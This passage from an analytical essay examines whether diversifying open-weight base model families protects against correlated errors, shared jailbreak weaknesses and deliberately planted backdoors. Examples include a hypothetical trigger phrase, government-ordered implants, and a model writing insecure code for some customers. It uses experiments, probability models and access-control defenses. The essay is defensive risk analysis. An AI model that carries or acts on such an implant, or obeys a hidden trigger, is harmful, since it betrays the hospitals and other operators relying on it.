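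The variance is zero only if all inputs are equally hard. If 1% of inputs each cause half of all programs to fail and the rest cause no failures, a program fails on 0.5% of inputs on average. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together on 0.0025% of inputs, but on average they do so on 0.25%, a hundred times as often.

### The experiment repeated with AI programmers

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the 1986 specification to AI agents. The agents used 23 models and five agent systems, and wrote 69 programs in three programming languages. Of these, 48 passed the 200 entry tests, and 27 of the 48 never failed on a million random inputs. But on 429 inputs, at least two programs failed, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently.

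Most of the failures came from two conditions in the specification that concern the smallest circle containing three points. Many programs instead computed the circle that passes through all three, which is too large when the points form an obtuse triangle. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from several agent systems. Of the 158 pairs of programs from different agent systems whose failure patterns could be compared, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs.

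Majority voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. One program, with 10,469 failures, accounts for more than half of the single-program average, and any two better programs can outvote it. Voting can't correct a mistake that two of the three programs share, which is presumably why the worst groups still failed on 419 inputs.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) used a wider range of tasks in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. They had twelve models solve 224 programming-contest problems and simulated votes among the solutions. Average reliability rose from 0.88 for a single solution to 0.91 for a vote of five. This was 44% of the gain expected if failures were independent, which implies that independence would have raised reliability to roughly 0.95. When all five solutions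 came from one model, voting achieved only 24% of the possible gain.

Mixing models nearly doubled the benefit of voting, while mixing programming languages or prompts made much less difference. The mixed groups sometimes included close relatives, such as Qwen2.5 and Qwen2.5-Coder, so groups drawn strictly from different families might do somewhat better. The calculation treats all of a problem's tests as equally hard, so some of the measured correlation may come from hard tests rather than similar models.

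Counting different failure patterns can also overstate diversity. When Nogueira and colleagues inspected 34 faulty solutions to one problem, they found 16 different patterns of failed tests, but most came from the same bad shortcut.

No combination of models beat the best single model. GPT-OSS alone reached a reliability of 0.98, while the strongest pair, GPT-OSS with GPT-4.1-mini, reached 0.97. Someone who cares only about ordinary mistakes may therefore do best with one very good model, but this offers no protection if that model contains an implant.

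### Models that choose the same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used multiple-choice tests to measure how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, across more than 350 models. On a Stanford leaderboard, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if models chose randomly among the wrong answers. On a Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, it was 42%, compared with 13% expected by chance.

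Most of this agreement remains even when models come from different companies. In a regression on the Hugging Face data, the baseline agreement rate is about 40% for pairs that share neither a company nor an architecture. Sharing a company adds about seven percentage points, and sharing an architecture adds about eight. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even when their companies and architectures differed. One model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two.

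The comparison with random choice somewhat exaggerates the problem. Test writers deliberately include tempting wrong answers, so even unrelated models would often pick the same ones. Models may also favor certain answer letters. Ali (2026, *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*) found that, apart from overall skill, the largest pattern in 24 models' errors was a letter preference, although this pattern depended on one small Llama model.

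Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, compared only models from different developers. Their measure is

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

where the expected agreement is that of two independent models with the same accuracies. If two models would agree on 40% of questions by chance but actually agree on 70%, κ is 0.3/0.6, or 0.5. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and found higher κ among the more capable ones. The difficulty of the questions explained little of this trend.

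That would make diversification less effective, because the models people most want to use would also be the most alike. Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier, but the 2026 studies of newer models suggest the same pattern.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on mathematics problems without answer options. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 problems, or 5.2%. A statistical model fitted to the correlation between every pair of models predicted 2.3%, so an average correlation between pairs can understate how often all models fail together. The 5.2% rate is based on only 17 failures and has a 95% confidence interval of 3.0% to 8.1%. An error in the answer key would also look the same as a problem that no model can solve.

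Chen also compared errors within and across families in a smaller set of 15 models. On a hard benchmark, the average error correlation was 0.40 between models of the same family and 0.38 between models of different families. On an easier mixture of tests, the averages were 0.53 and 0.46.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found still higher correlations in forecasting. The errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini correlated at 0.74 to 0.82 over 568 questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The human figures come from earlier research, so the comparison is rough.

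### How much a change of family reduces joint mistakes

The most direct test used open-weight models. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, took 15 of them from five families and measured how often two models accept the same false claim. If the models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the rate at which both accept one is

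p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The researchers used a simple classifier to read each model's judgment from its internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families rather than the same family lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation also fell, but the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

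The formula shows why the benefit is so small. If two models each accept 20% of false claims and their errors are independent, 4% of false claims will get past both. A correlation of 0.36 raises that to 9.8%, and lowering the correlation to 0.26 only brings it down to 8.2%. A slightly less accurate second model could easily cancel that 1.6-point gain.

Correlation matters much more when failures are rare. If each model fails once in 1,000 cases, independence predicts a joint failure once in a million, while a correlation of 0.26 raises that to about once in 3,800. (This assumes that rare failures are as correlated as common ones, which Gorbett and colleagues' averages don't establish.)

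Choosing models for their differences helps a little. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) measured how different two models were by how poorly their answers to the same open-ended prompts compressed together, after correcting for length and character frequencies. Groups of five models chosen to differ by this measure gave wrong majority answers on 11.4% of questions, compared with 12.7% for equally capable groups. Tieman and Markou attribute the modest effect partly to the limited diversity among their 38 models, even though these came from 20 providers.

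### Ordinary mistakes and deliberate implants

None of these correlations applies to the phrase "blue lantern at noon". Models make the same ordinary mistakes because they are given the same hard problems and trained on similar text. The phrase is not a hard problem, and there is no reason to expect an unrelated model to treat it as an instruction.

The correlation between implants in different families depends on how the implants got there, which a benchmark can't measure. If an employee of Alder plants the phrase during Heron's post-training, another publisher's model will almost certainly not respond to it, even if the two models share 40% of their wrong answers on a benchmark. But two families that make very different mistakes could both respond to the phrase if one government ordered both publishers to plant it.

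Accidental faults are closer to what the studies measured. If Heron confuses two drugs because it was trained on a widely copied web page with that error, another family may well make the same mistake.

### How many attacks does it take?

Attackers can also look for weaknesses that nobody planted. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* introduces a measure of how far models share such weaknesses. For a pool of M models, systemic adversarial robustness (SAR) is

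SAR = (fewest distinct inputs that together break a chosen share of the pool) / M

An input breaks a language model here if it gets the model to give a harmful answer. A model counts as broken if at least one of the chosen inputs breaks it.

In a pool of Heron and two other invented models, Kestrel and Wren, one input breaks both Heron and Kestrel, and another breaks only Wren. No input breaks all three.

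An attacker needs one input to break at least two-thirds of the pool, so SAR is 1/3. The attacker needs both inputs to break the whole pool, so SAR is 2/3. SAR for the whole pool would fall to 1/3, the lowest possible value, if a single input worked on all three models, and would rise to 1 if every input worked on only one. Testing the three models separately would give the same result in all these cases, because an attacker can break every model in each of them.

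A high SAR can also mean that no set of inputs can break the chosen share of the pool, because SAR is defined as 1 in that case.

The experiments tested whether learning from the same teacher makes models share more weaknesses. The researchers compared pools of open models with descendants fine-tuned on outputs from DeepSeek-R1, and then with descendants trained further on outputs attributed to Claude Opus 4.6. Other developers had fine-tuned and published some of these descendants. The eight-model pool came from five providers. The six-model pool was much less varied, with five Qwen models and one Llama model.

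| Mean number of inputs needed to break every model | Original models | After training on DeepSeek-R1 outputs | After further training on Claude Opus 4.6 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-model pool | 5.408 | 4.072 | 3.824 |
| Six-model pool | 3.258 | 3.072 | 1.728 |

SAR fell from 0.68 to 0.48 for the whole eight-model pool and from 0.54 to 0.29 for the six-model pool. Of the two teachers, DeepSeek-R1 had the larger effect on the eight-model pool and Claude Opus 4.6 on the six-model pool.

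The models may also have become easier to attack individually, since fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards regardless of the teacher. In a separate pool of ten small language models, individual robustness fell by 5.3%, while SAR for breaking 85% of the pool fell by 15.0%. An experiment with 20 image classifiers separates the two effects better. After the classifiers learned from one teacher, an attacker needed substantially fewer distinct inputs, although attacks on individual classifiers were barely more successful than before.

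A useful control would be to give each language model in a pool a different teacher. If SAR fell just as much, fine-tuning in general would be the likely cause.

The numbers are also upper bounds, because finding the smallest set of inputs is computationally hard and the search may miss a smaller one. Part of the fall could be due to an easier search. I think the results are decent evidence that a shared teacher makes a pool easier to attack, but not precise estimates of how much easier. They also don't show that a teacher passes on a hidden trigger.

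### Which faults would a second family stop?

Ghanem lists what two AI systems can share, including training data, ancestry, training methods and surrounding tools. Choosing a different vendor removes the shared training methods and some of the shared ancestry, but usually not the shared data. Ghanem doesn't list governments, which could also cause the same fault in several families.

| Origin of the fault | Does a second family help? |
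|---|---|
| A publisher or its employee plants a behavior | Yes, unless the other publisher builds on the affected weights or outputs |
| A government orders publishers to plant a behavior | Only if the other publisher is beyond its reach |
| An outsider poisons web text | Perhaps, if the other publisher didn't collect the text or the poison doesn't work in its model |
| A teacher model passes on a fault | Not if both families learned the fault from it |
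| A developer further down the lineage plants a behavior | Yes, but so does another derivative of the same base |
| Common errors in training text, or hard tasks | A little |
| An attacker finds a weakness after release | Often, but less so if the families share a teacher |
| A tool around the model is faulty | No, if both models use the tool |

Poisoned web text is the most uncertain case. Publishers filter web text differently and train on it in different proportions. In the pretraining experiment described earlier, the same kind of poison worked far more often in the largest model than in the smallest, although both had the same architecture. The same poison could easily work in one family and fail in another. Testing this would require adding identical poisoned documents to the training data of several differently built models.

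A shared teacher model can pass on only what its outputs teach. If Alder's competitor trains a model on Heron's answers to ordinary questions, the blue lantern phrase probably never appears in them, so the new model isn't directly trained to obey it. A habit such as writing insecure code is much easier to pass on because it appears in the outputs. Sharing a teacher is already common. DeepSeek used R1's outputs to train both Qwen and Llama models, so models from different families can have the same teacher.

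Using a second base family doesn't protect against faults outside the weights. If the hospital runs both of its chatbots through the same agent software, with the same document search and access permissions, a flaw in that software affects both, much as in the CrowdStrike outage.

Government pressure is the hardest shared cause to rule out because, although nobody has documented a case, an order might be secret. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Xiaomi are all subject to Chinese law, and Meta, Google, IBM and NVIDIA to American law.

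Measured concentration can be much higher when model families are grouped by their publishers' government. DeepSeek and Xiaomi, the two leading families in the OpenRouter figures for January 2026, have publishers under the same government and together account for 58.3% of tokens. Counting them as one group doubles the minimum concentration index from 0.17 to 0.34 and reduces the effective number of equal groups to at most 2.9.

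A hospital worried about a Chinese government order would gain little by backing up a Qwen model with a DeepSeek one, since both developers are Chinese. A Mistral model, from France, would be a better backup, as long as Mistral hadn't trained it on outputs from an affected model.

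## Would more base families limit the damage from one implant?

A backup from an unrelated publisher can protect one hospital from an implant in its main model. In a simple probability model of the whole population of derivatives, however, spreading them over more base families makes very large failures much rarer and small ones more common, but leaves the average damage unchanged. The average falls only under further assumptions. The main one is that attackers prefer large targets, which seems likely.

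### The same average, with fewer disasters

Let family i have a share sᵢ of all derivatives. Each family carries an implant with probability p, and a fraction r of that family's derivatives keep it. The expected share of derivatives with a working implant is then

r(s₁p + s₂p + s₃p + …) = rp

because the shares add up to 1. The number of families and their sizes make no difference to this average, but they do affect the spread around it. The variance is

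r²p(1 − p)[ρ + (1 − ρ)H]

where ρ is the correlation between implants in different families and H is the concentration index. If implants are independent, ρ is 0 and the variance is proportional to H. If either all families carry an implant or none do, ρ is 1, H drops out of the formula, and extra families achieve nothing.

This example uses p = 0.05, r = 1 and independent implants. The values are illustrative, since nobody knows p, and r was usually below 1 in the fine-tuning experiments. The model also assumes that an implant reaches a whole family, as might happen if the publisher's management ordered the implant. The table gives the probability that implants reach at least a given share of derivatives in two populations. One has four families with shares of 69, 11, 10 and 10%, close to those of new derivatives in February 2026, and the other has ten equal families.

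| Share of derivatives reached | Shares of 69, 11, 10 and 10% | Ten equal families | Ten equal families, plus a 1% chance that all fail together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% or more | 18.5% | 40.1% | 40.7% |
| 20% or more | 5.7% | 8.6% | 9.5% |
| 30% or more | 5.0% | 1.2% | 2.1% |
| 50% or more | 5.0% | 0.006% | 1.0% |

In the concentrated population, implants reach half of all derivatives whenever the largest family has one, which happens 5% of the time. With ten equal families, five would have to carry implants at once, which has a chance of about one in 16,000. But having more families also raises the chance that at least one carries an implant from about 19% to 40%. Diversity therefore makes smaller failures more frequent and larger ones less frequent, with the threshold somewhere between 20% and 30% of derivatives.

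The last column adds a cause that hits every family together, such as poisoned web text that all publishers collect. A 1% chance of this raises the probability of the worst outcome from 0.006% to about 1%. Adding families cannot bring it below 1%, and five equal families already bring it down to 1.1%. In the formula, this common cause corresponds to a ρ of only about 0.16. So once there are a handful of families of similar size, whether they share a cause of failure matters more than whether someone adds another.

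For ordinary errors, ρ is well above zero. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) reports that adding providers in simulated financial markets does not address the main driver of correlated failure. For deliberate implants, ρ could be much lower.

Ordinary software shows a similar pattern in simulation. *Quantifying Cybersecurity Effectiveness of Software Diversity* (Chen, Garcia-Lebron and colleagues, 2021) modeled an office network of 2,003 computers and gave an attacker exploits for a growing share of its vulnerabilities. The damage rose in sudden jumps when all the computers ran the same software, but gradually when each program came in ten independently written versions. An attacker with exploits for every vulnerability did almost the same total damage in both cases, if each version was equally likely to be vulnerable.

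### When a large failure does more than its share of harm

Even if the average number of models that fail stays the same, having more base families can reduce the harm if one failure of 1,000 models is worse than ten failures of 100. Suppose one team repairs broken systems one at a time. If n systems fail together, the average system waits for about n/2 repairs, so the total downtime is about n²/2 repair times. Ten times as many simultaneous failures therefore cause about a hundred times as much downtime.

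If harm grows with the square of the affected share, expected harm is the variance of that share plus the square of its average. This is 0.0266 for the concentrated population and 0.0073 for the ten equal families, so concentration makes expected harm 3.7 times as large.

*On Software Diversification, Correlated Failures and Risk Management* reaches a similar conclusion for a company's network. When systems share software and fail at the same time, repairs take longer, so uniform systems have a higher expected loss. Even a company that is indifferent to risk therefore gains from variety, whereas spreading risk in insurance and investment leaves the expected loss unchanged and appeals only to people who dislike risk.

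The argument is weaker for open-weight derivatives because thousands of separate owners repair their own models rather than waiting for one team. But they may still all be waiting for the same repaired release from Alder and the same few specialists who can test it. Simultaneous failures can also overload the fallback. If one hospital's chatbot goes down, its patients can phone, but the phone lines may not cope if every chatbot in the region goes down on the same morning.

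### A large family as a target

The model so far assumes that implants occur at random, with a fixed probability for each family. An attacker who can afford to bribe only one employee would instead choose the publisher whose base has the most derivatives. If the attempt succeeds with probability q, the expected share affected is q × r × the largest share. Reducing the largest share from 69% to 10% cuts this by a factor of almost seven, so diversity does lower the expected loss from a targeted attack.

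Having more base families limits the damage by raising the attacker's costs. An attacker who can afford three bribes reaches 30% of derivatives in the ten-family population. In one experiment, Chen and colleagues gave their attacker two exploits for each kind of software and made one version in five vulnerable. Up to ten versions brought no significant benefit, because the attacker had an exploit for every vulnerable version. Adding versions beyond ten helped, but with diminishing returns after about sixty.

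Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, work out when a shared model becomes the better target. (Both work for the Federal Reserve but write in a personal capacity.) Their attacker can hit either one ordinary system or a model that K systems share. Attacking the shared model costs an extra amount C, which includes the greater risk of getting caught. If an ordinary target is worth v to the attacker, and each system behind the shared model is worth M, the shared model is the better choice when

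K > (C + v) / M

If C is $10 million and v and M are each $10,000, the shared model becomes the better target once more than 1,001 systems depend on it. Tighter security at the publisher raises C, which raises this threshold, so a large family with excellent security could be a less attractive target than a small, poorly secured one.

Above the threshold, Nagaraj and Lee let the attacker decide how much effort to spend. The gain is proportional to K, while the cost rises with the square of the attack's probability, so the best probability for the attacker is proportional to K. If the same holds for each of several families, pᵢ = c × sᵢ for some constant c, and the expected share affected becomes

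r(s₁ × cs₁ + s₂ × cs₂ + …) = rcH

Expected damage is now proportional to the concentration index. With c = 0.1 and r = 1, it is 5.1% for the concentrated population and 1.0% for the ten equal families. The paper's parameters are illustrative too, so this result supports the direction of the effect but not its size.

A publisher that plants a behavior in its own model can reach only the derivatives of that model, so the damage can't exceed that family's share, which is at most 69% in one population and 10% in the other. If all publishers are equally likely to do this, the expected damage is still rp. More diversity lowers the expected damage only if publishers with widely used models, or the governments with authority over them, are more likely to try. An order to several publishers at once would raise the maximum damage to their combined share.

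Past incidents are a poor guide to any of these probabilities. Nagaraj and Lee point out that most recorded attacks come from criminals looking for profit, who prefer easy targets and have little reason to bring down a whole system. A hostile state might have such a reason, but its attempts would be rare and make up very little of the record.

The right measure of diversity depends on the attacker as well. Neti, Somayaji and Locasto (2012), in *Software diversity*, borrow a set of diversity numbers from ecology:

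Nₐ = (s₁ᵃ + s₂ᵃ + s₃ᵃ + …)^(1/(1 − a))

Setting a to 0 counts the families, setting it to 2 gives 1/H, and letting it grow without limit gives 1 divided by the largest share. For shares of 69, 11, 10 and 10%, the results are 4, 2.0 and 1.4. The last figure applies to an attacker who can choose one family, for whom the population is hardly more diverse than a monoculture.

### Auditing ten bases instead of one

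More families also mean more bases to check. If the number of experts is fixed, each base gets less attention, and p may rise.

Suppose the experts, all working on one base, could cut its chance of carrying an undetected implant from 5% to 1%, with each tenth of their effort cutting the chance by the same factor. If all derivatives came from that base, the expected share of derivatives affected would be 1%. If the experts instead divided their time equally among ten equal families, each base's chance would fall only to 4.3%, and the expected share affected would also be 4.3%, more than four times as high as with a single base.

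More base families would still make the worst outcome much less likely. The chance that implants reach at least half of all derivatives is 1% with a single well-audited base and about 0.003% with ten neglected ones. If harm grows with the square of the affected share, average harm is about 40% lower with the ten families.

The example also overstates how well auditing works, since no audit can currently rule out an implant. If the experts could cut the chance of an implant in a single base only from 5% to 4%, splitting their time across ten bases would leave each at 4.9%, and the trade-off would almost disappear. The objection will become stronger as auditing tools improve, although better tools would probably work on several families, so each further audit would take less work.

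Chen and colleagues simulated cases in which diversifying a network meant using software that was more likely to be vulnerable. They compared a network with uniform software, where each program had a 10% chance of being vulnerable, with a diverse one, where each version had a 20% chance. The diverse network suffered 1.5 times as much damage from an attacker who could exploit every vulnerability. In another simulation, moving about half of the computers to an operating system that was twice as likely to be vulnerable raised the share of compromised applications from 37% to 45%.

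In a message to a security mailing list, Geer (2005) described a paper from a workshop on security economics that found the opposite. It found that adding a second platform reduces a firm's overall risk even if the new platform is less secure than the old one. The results may not conflict, because Chen and colleagues measured average damage, while a firm may care most about losing everything at once. Even a less secure second platform makes that less likely.

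For base models, then, the security of the added families matters a great deal, because nine new families from careless publishers could raise p by more than any audit would have lowered it.

### Variety between organizations and within one

If each hospital runs one base model and p is 5% for every family, using more families across hospitals doesn't make any one hospital easier to attack. Each still has a 5% chance of running a base with an implant.

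More base families do help an attacker who is willing to hit any hospital. That attacker needs only one family with an implant, and the chance that at least one has an implant rises from 19% to 40%. More families would also make something that many organizations contribute to less safe, unless someone checks the contributions. If ten coding assistants on ten different bases can all add code to one public library, an implant in any one of those bases is enough to put a security hole in the library.

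Organizations face the same problem internally if they use several bases carelessly. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, explain that duplicate servers protect a service if an attacker has to disable all of them, but give the attacker more ways in if breaking into one is enough to corrupt the rest.

Suppose the hospital has two base models from unrelated publishers, each with an independent 5% chance of containing an implant that activates on a certain date. How much damage an implant could do depends on how the hospital uses the two models.

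| Arrangement | Chance that an implant can cause a harmful action | Chance that implants can halt the whole service |
|---|---|---|
| One base | 5% | 5% |
| Two bases, each handling half of the requests | 9.75% | 0.25% |
| Two bases, with action only when they agree | At most 0.25% | 9.75% |

Splitting the requests between two bases keeps half of the service running if one fails, but it nearly doubles the chance that something harmful happens somewhere. Comparing the outputs makes harm less likely, because both bases would have to carry implants that call for the same action on the same day, but it makes interruptions more likely, because either base can stop the service by producing a different output. For access to patient records, the hospital would probably accept the interruptions. Adding a 1% chance of a common cause raises the risk from 0.25% to 1.25%, which is still a quarter of the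 risk with one base.

Comparing models works best on their actions, because even two uncompromised models rarely word an answer identically, but a program can easily detect when only one of them tries to send a file to an unknown address. The models need different bases, since agents built on one model can fail simultaneously on the same inputs, as *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) notes.

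When choosing a checker, the two models with the best individual scores may not make the best pair. Littlewood and Strigini show this for intrusion detectors, programs that watch a network for attacks. Their method is to estimate how often each detector misses each type of attack and then look for complementary weaknesses. The same calculation works for two models that review code. Suppose half of the faults are open doors, such as missing passwords, and half are subtle errors in cryptography. Models A and B each miss 10% of the open doors and 50% of the subtle errors. Model C has the opposite weakness, missing 50% and 10%. All three miss 30% of faults overall. If their misses are independent within each type, A and B together miss

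½ × 0.1 × 0.1 + ½ × 0.5 × 0.5 = 13%

while A and C together miss

½ × 0.1 × 0.5 + ½ × 0.5 × 0.1 = 5%

To do this calculation, a buyer needs test results for each type of fault, because an overall average would make all three models look the same.

### Leaving a compromised base

After someone discovers an implant, the damage depends on how long the affected models stay in use. An owner can wait for repaired weights or move to another family. The move is fastest if the hospital has already fine-tuned and tested a chatbot on a second base and only has to switch it on. A hospital without a second chatbot can still make the move faster by keeping its training examples and test questions in a form that doesn't depend on Heron, and by putting the model behind a standard interface. Neti and colleagues make this last point about software libraries, which people can replace at will only if the alternatives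 accept the same commands.

Unlike most products, open weights can be copied by anyone without limit, so a small base family could replace a large one without first expanding production, provided it has a good enough model. A more diverse population makes such a model more likely to exist. The hospital should avoid fine-tuning the replacement on the old chatbot's answers, though, because they could pass on unwanted behavior.

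Leaving everyone to decide alone may not restore variety. Neti and colleagues analyze a game between two computer owners who both use a product that attackers have just compromised. Switching costs w, and using the same product as the other owner costs c in extra risk of attack. If w is less than c, the best outcome is for exactly one of them to switch. But neither knows what the other will do, and in the equilibrium where both choose at random, each stays with probability

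(c + w) / 2c

If the loss from switching products is half the loss from sharing one, each of the two has a 75% chance of staying with its current product. Both stay in 56% of cases and both switch in 6%, so they end up sharing a product 62% of the time.

A hospital that knows its model contains an implant has a stronger reason to switch base families than the owners in this game, who worry only about the next attack. The more realistic danger is that everyone switches to the same family, as many developers did when they moved from Mistral to Llama and then to Qwen. An association of hospitals could avoid this by agreeing in advance which members keep which family as a backup.

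Owners can move to another base only if they know that their model descends from the compromised one. If the trigger is a published phrase, anyone can test a model by typing it in. A date or an unknown trigger is harder to test for, so lineage records are then the main way to find the affected models. If 69% of derivatives come from one family, an owner without records can guess that family and will often be right. With ten equal families, a guess would be right one time in ten, so good records become more valuable as diversity increases.

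Current records are inadequate for this. Casper and colleagues examined the technical reports of widely used open-weight models, including ten popular families of language models from ten organizations, and found no mention of any method for tracing a model's provenance. Inferring parentage from the weights afterward would take millions of pairwise comparisons for a site the size of Hugging Face. Publishers could embed an identifying mark in the weights, but current marks can become undetectable after fine-tuning, quantization or merging, the usual ways of making a derivative.

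### Limits on what a model can do

Owners can also reduce the damage without changing the base model. In Cohere's test, the Qwen model's upload failed because the model had no internet connection, and a Llama or Mistral model's upload would have failed for the same reason.

Limits on permissions work in the same way. Nagaraj and Lee suggest removing a coding agent's credentials for live systems and giving it read-only files. A customer service agent can lose the ability to make payments and leave its emails as drafts for a person to send. They argue that such limits must be in place beforehand, because detecting a payment after it has gone out doesn't reverse it. In simulations by Chen and colleagues, one of the two most effective defenses was tight access control, which blocks every connection or function call that nobody has explicitly authorized. The other was to reduce vulnerabilities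 or keep exploits out of attackers' hands.

Dividing derivatives equally among ten base families would limit the damage from one family's implant to 10% of derivatives. Limits on access would achieve roughly the same in the concentrated population, where the largest family has 69%, if they contained the implant in about 86% of deployments. They would also cut the expected share affected from 5% to 0.7%, while diversity alone doesn't reduce that share in the basic model. If all families failed together, limits on access would keep the harm to 14% of deployments, but diversity would not help.

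The 86% figure may not be realistic. Every operator has to set the limits separately, and those who ignored security warnings about flagged models will probably be slow to do this too. Nobody seems to have measured how many deployments of open-weight models have such limits. Agents also need some access to be useful, and an implant can use any permission the agent has.

An organization can also limit damage by splitting its agents into isolated segments. Nagaraj and Lee calculate that with m segments, an attack that starts in one can reach at most 1/m of the agents. They rate this above model variety as a defense against attacks that spread, because an attacker can overcome variety with more effort. But the segments need separate credentials and suppliers, or an attacker can enter all of them at once. If every segment runs the same base, an implant with a date trigger can activate in all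 of them at once. The segments still limit what each model can reach, but they don't stop the models from failing on the same day. Using different bases in different segments would prevent that.

Access limits are weakest when the harm is in the model's work itself, as with the less secure code that some models wrote for certain customers. Here a reviewer model from an unrelated family adds protection that access limits can't, as long as it doesn't have the same bias, which is why DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-Coder would be a bad pair.

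## What would a more diverse set of base models cost in capability and money?

Derivatives could become more diverse without anyone training a new base model. Llama, Gemma and Mistral already exist, and in the earlier calculation about five families of similar size brought most of the benefit. Users who switched to them would lose some capability if the new base were worse, and switching would take effort. For small fine-tuned models on routine tasks, both the loss and the effort look modest. Adding a new family is much more expensive, at $100 million or more by one estimate.

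### The gap at the frontier

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open model's lag in days. Raschka takes the model's score on a general capability index, finds the first day a publicly available closed model scored at least as high, and counts the days since then. Artificial Analysis, which compiles the index, describes it in *开放权重模型比较* as an item response theory estimate. This method, also used in school testing, estimates each model's ability and each test's difficulty together, so it can put models on one scale even if they took different tests.

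On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with 337 points. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, had 323 points, which Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier. A buyer who rules out Chinese models therefore gives up 14 points, or about three months of progress. (The best closed model scored 368.)

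The three-month figure is rough because the closed frontier moves in jumps. The 84-day difference between the two lags is just the time between the releases of Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. If Ergo had scored slightly above Fable 5, its lag could have been up to 84 days shorter.

Other estimates of the gap between open and closed models vary too. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions publishers can't train on. Public benchmarks could also distort comparisons between open families. If one publisher fits its models more closely to public tests than another does, part of its lead on those tests won't carry over to actual use.

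These gaps are little help to a hospital choosing a small model to fine-tune. Ergo has roughly a trillion weights, which take up about 500 gigabytes even at 4 bits each. Models with fewer than 10 billion weights account for about 75% of the downloads that Lambert and Brand track, and a publisher can lead at the frontier without offering a good small model. Qwen also has competition among small models. In Lambert and Brand's May 2026 count, the most downloaded model with 7 to 9 billion weights was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with 152.4 million downloads, ahead of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with 133.8 million.

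### Small models before and after fine-tuning

*Can One Adapted Model Do It All?* (Laskar, Fu and Bhushan TN, 2026) compared thirteen small models on customer-support work at Dialpad, a business phone company. Four tasks used public data, and four used transcripts of real calls. Each score below averages the accuracy of a model's labels and the word overlap between its written answers and reference answers. The "after" columns give scores for models fine-tuned on one task each.

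| Base model | Public tasks, before | Public tasks, after | Call transcripts, before | Call transcripts, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 51.9 | 58.7 | 48.9 | 67.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 51.6 | 58.6 | 44.7 | 69.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.4 | 58.0 | 42.3 | 69.2 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 48.7 | 55.7 | 36.3 | 64.2 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 49.3 | 58.9 | 42.2 | 68.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 51.4 | 57.1 | 41.9 | 68.1 |

Llama-3.1-8B is 19 months older than Qwen3.5-9B. Before fine-tuning, it trailed Qwen by 3.5 points on the public tasks and 6.6 on the call transcripts. After fine-tuning, it trailed by 0.7 points on the public tasks and led by 1.6 on the transcripts. Mistral finished three to five points behind the best model of similar size.

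The choice of base model matters a little more for a hospital chatbot, because it has to handle several tasks. When Laskar and colleagues trained a single model on all four tasks in each of two sets, Llama scored just under two points below Qwen3.5-9B on both.

The gaps may be small partly because of the test. The Qwen model with 4 billion weights did about as well as the one with 9 billion, so after fine-tuning the tasks may be too easy to separate good base models from very good ones. Scoring by word overlap also gives no credit for an answer that is better than the reference.

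A very different task gave a similar result. In Huang, Drietomský and colleagues (2026), in *How Small Can You Go?*, a team at Mastercard had models extract merchant names, addresses and other fields from card transaction records. It scored them by F1, which combines the share of extracted fields that are correct with the share of true fields that the model finds. With each model's better prompt, F1 before fine-tuning was 38% for Cohere's Aya, 62% for Gemma 3, 70% for Llama 3.1 and 76% for Qwen 3.5. After training with adapters, all four scored between 95.7% and 96.8%. (The Llama model had 8 billion weights and the others 3 to 4 billion.)

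The team used the test data to pick each model's best checkpoint, which makes all the final scores somewhat too high. Qwen got every field right in 91.7% of records and Gemma in 90.0%. Even a gap this small can matter at Mastercard's scale, because Gemma would produce 16,500 more faulty records per million. But the difference in the test was only 20 records out of 1,213 and could be due to chance.

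Fine-tuning narrows the gap by teaching a weaker base model the labels, formats and conventions it lacks, but it needs enough examples. One of the public tasks, answering questions from a software company's help pages, had only 200 training examples, and full fine-tuning lowered Qwen3-8B's score on it from 49.0 to 39.6. The base model's ability probably matters more where training data are scarce or the work is open-ended. The software company's coding assistant might therefore lose more by changing model families than the hospital's chatbot, but neither study tested coding.

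### What a new family costs its publisher

The ATOM Project (American Truly Open Models), a campaign started by Nathan Lambert, gives the clearest public estimate of what a competitive publisher needs. Its founding essay, Interconnects' *Towards American Truly Open Models* (August 2025), sets the minimum at 10,000 leading GPUs, the chips used to train models. Such a lab would typically also have fifty to a few hundred staff. Lambert estimated that access to the GPUs would cost at least $100 million, according to a press report quoted by Slashdot.

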